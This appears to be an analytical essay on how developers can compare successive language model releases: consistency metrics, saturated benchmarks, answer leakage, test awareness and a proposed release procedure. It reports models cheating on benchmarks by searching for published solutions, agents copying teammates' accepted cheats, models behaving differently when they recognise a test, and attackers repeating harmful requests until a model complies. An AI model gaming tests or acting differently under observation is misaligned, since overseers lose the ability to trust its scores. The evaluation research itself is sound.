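Most benchmarks report average success, which can conceal unreliable behaviour. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could measure success in three ways:

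- on a single try at a question;
- at least once in four tries across a family;
- consistently, over repeated tries and close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. They averaged 85.8% on the consistency measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

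A model with a high single-try score can be less reliable over repeated tries. If it has a 97% chance of being right on each try and the tries are independent, it gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. This matters to someone who relies on a model for the same routine job every day, and it matters for safety because an attacker can repeat a harmful request until the model complies. A model that refuses 97% of the time has about a 46% chance of complying at least once in 20 independent attempts.

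The usual win rate against a previous checkpoint also doesn't measure how consistent a model's answers are. A developer can measure this by sampling several answers to each prompt from both versions, but then has to generate and judge more answers.

Of the remaining errors, 73% were in visual perception, where more reasoning helped much less than it did with text. The exam covers single questions and doesn't test agents or harmful requests, so a perfect score would leave most of alignment unmeasured.

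### Scores that reach the ceiling

Absolute benchmarks saturate too. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, report that models score above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, and introduce a harder test of 2,500 questions, Humanity's Last Exam.

New tests can saturate almost at once. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could find a way into a realistic company network that the institute had built with no deliberate weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every test and GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one. The scores separate the older model sharply from the newer two, but they can't show whether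 a later model is more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Replacing a saturated test breaks the continuity of scores, just as replacing a baseline does, and the new scores depend partly on how the new test's questions were chosen. According to the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam was compiled by trying every question on leading models and rejecting any that a model answered correctly. Low early scores were therefore built into the test.

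Kelly and colleagues used a milder filter. A question qualified only if at least one of five existing models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Some of those errors were probably due to chance and would not recur. A newer model that wasn't used to select the questions therefore has an advantage over those five, much as a model has an advantage over its predecessor when tested on the predecessor's past mistakes.

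A saturated test can still detect a regression, even though it can no longer show improvement. If every version for two years has refused at least 99% of a set of harmful requests, a score of 93% is an obvious warning. Safety tests are often more useful for detecting regressions than for measuring progress.

### Answers that leak

A model can pass a test because it has seen the answers, either in its training data or, if it is an agent, by finding them while taking the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second problem "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is supposed to imitate. One of NIST's examples is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks.

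*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating raised scores on a public cybersecurity benchmark. The study gave 22 models 23 tasks and checked 1,518 runs individually. On average, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the records from the same benchmark, so the amount of cheating found seems to depend heavily on the models and on how closely someone checks the records.

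Leaks can distort a comparison between versions. If the old version passed 30% of the tasks honestly and the new one has the average results above, the score rises by 11.5 points while honest success falls by about 4. Newer versions may also have an unfair advantage without cheating, because their training data extends later and is more likely to include published answers.

The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. A team that adds such instructions between two releases can no longer compare the releases' scores.

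Keeping the questions private is a better defence. Gray Swan withholds its questions for this reason, and Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of theirs. But outsiders can't check whether a private question is fair or scored correctly.

### Harms that no test includes

A benchmark covers only the situations its makers thought to include. For example, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six models and 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the records showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest.

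A model could therefore do well when tested alone and badly in a team. The cheating also carried over to a new problem that came with no record of other agents' work. On that problem, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

User reports can also reveal problems that fixed categories miss. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into categories such as destructive actions and sycophancy, and labeled 43.1% "other misalignment", sometimes alongside a more specific label. That share may partly result from poor sorting, and nobody verified the reports. They can suggest what to test next, though they can't show how common any fault is.

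### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and in 2026 test awareness affected a larger share of Anthropic's audit sessions with each new Claude model. Running the older version on the same scenarios doesn't remove the difference in test awareness between them.

A team can check whether each version behaves differently in sessions where it seems to recognise the test. But those sessions may involve the least realistic scenarios, so the team has to compare sessions within the same scenario. The team also needs a reliable way to tell whether the model recognised the test, which is difficult if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

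Live comparisons with the previous version have the advantage that requests from real users don't look like tests. But they are unsuitable for studying dangerous situations, because a failure could hurt someone. Users who judge the answers may also reward flattery.

### Which faults each reference can detect

| Fault | Previous version | Fixed baseline | Absolute benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | No. A preference for one developer's models mostly cancels out, but a preference for length doesn't | No. A preference for one developer's models can also distort the result | Avoids it if an answer key or program does the scoring, but not if a model does |
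| Particular losses | Yes, if the team examines results by prompt and category | Partly. Two versions can both lose to a strong baseline even if one has got worse | Yes, for the abilities and harms it covers |
| Gradual drift | No, if each loss is too small to notice | Yes, until the win rate saturates, if the judge can recognise the loss | Yes, if every version takes the same test under the same conditions |
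| Circular progress | No | Partly. The win rate may stop rising, but it reflects only one opponent | Yes, on the quality it measures, because scores on one scale can't form a circle |
| Unknown faults | Sometimes, if a judge notices something unexpected and can report it | Sometimes, for the same reason | Rarely, because its makers choose what to score |

Agreement among the three references is strong evidence only if their errors come from different sources, for example if people judge one comparison and a program scores the benchmark. If the same language model judges all three, its biases can favour the same version on all of them.

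### A combined procedure

A team could combine the references like this:

1. Before training the new version, choose the measures, the largest acceptable loss on each, and a set of prompts reserved for the final test.
2. Compare the new version with the previous one on the reserved prompts. Show the answers in both orders, estimate the win rate at equal length, and read the losses on serious subjects such as medicine.
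3. Compare the new version with a frozen early version and several versions in between. A team with 16 earlier versions could go back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 releases, which takes five comparisons instead of 16.
4. Run the new version and those five earlier ones on the current absolute benchmarks, with the same instructions and scoring. Repeat each question where consistency matters.
5. Compare each score with the best that any released version has achieved under these conditions, adding the record holder to the rerun if it isn't among the five. Hold back the release if a loss exceeds its limit.
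6. Ask people to use the new version without a checklist, and give someone the authority to stop the release because of what they find. Afterwards, monitor user reports and keep the previous version ready to restore.

Step 5 is the main protection against drift. Suppose a team allows a rise of up to one percentage point in the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Version 4 complied with 2.0%, version 8 with 2.8% and version 9 with 3.4%. Version 9 passes a comparison with version 8 but fails one with version 4. The team then has to fix the fault or explain publicly why it is raising the limit.

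The long comparisons in step 3 can reveal circular preferences or a slow decline in overall preference. The absolute tests in step 4 measure the harms on a scale, and unscripted use in step 6 might reveal a fault like the GPT-4o update's flattery before anyone has written a test for it.

### What the procedure costs

Comparing a model with its previous version on 1,000 prompts takes 2,000 verdicts if each pair of answers is judged in both orders. Comparing it with five earlier versions takes 10,000, before any repeats. The team can reuse the old versions' saved answers until it changes the prompts. It then has to run those versions again, so it has to keep the old models and the software they depend on working.

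Xu and colleagues propose a way to rank a new model among many others with fewer comparisons. Their method pairs models of similar strength, as some chess tournaments do with players, and would take 5 comparisons instead of 19 in a field of 20. It suits a leaderboard better than a search for drift, because it would seldom compare a new version with a much weaker early one.

Checking a tight limit on a rare harm requires a large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 2.0% to 3.4%, a team would need about 1,650 harmful requests for each version if it used separate samples. Giving both versions the same requests usually reduces the number needed.

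More checks also mean more false alarms. Comparing a model with five earlier versions on ten measures takes 50 checks, so the team has to repeat tests that give worrying results or require stronger evidence, and both delay good updates.

Human testing is expensive at scale. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long competition with AISI in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 per success, not counting staff or computing costs. According to the tracker, Gray Swan has run 19 such challenges since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million.

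Those participants had 44 specified behaviours to aim for. Such a competition is good at measuring how easily people can cause a known harm, but it gives them little reason to report an unfamiliar one. Unscripted testing needs a smaller group with more time and freedom, and its results are harder to compare between versions.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Controlling for length made a leaderboard of different models harder to manipulate. Tests on past opponents exposed weaknesses in game-playing programs that were not visible in their ratings. In simulations of medical software, limits based on every approved version prevented gradual decline but slowed improvement, and their error control weakened when conditions changed over time.

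The case for rerunning old versions rests mainly on logic. The best-known example of unscripted testing is discouraging, because OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

No published study seems to have tried the whole procedure on a series of language model releases. A developer that has kept its old checkpoints could do so by running the procedure on each past release candidate in order, using only information available at the time. The developer would then need to count how many of the updates it later withdrew or repaired would have failed, and how many successful updates would have failed too.
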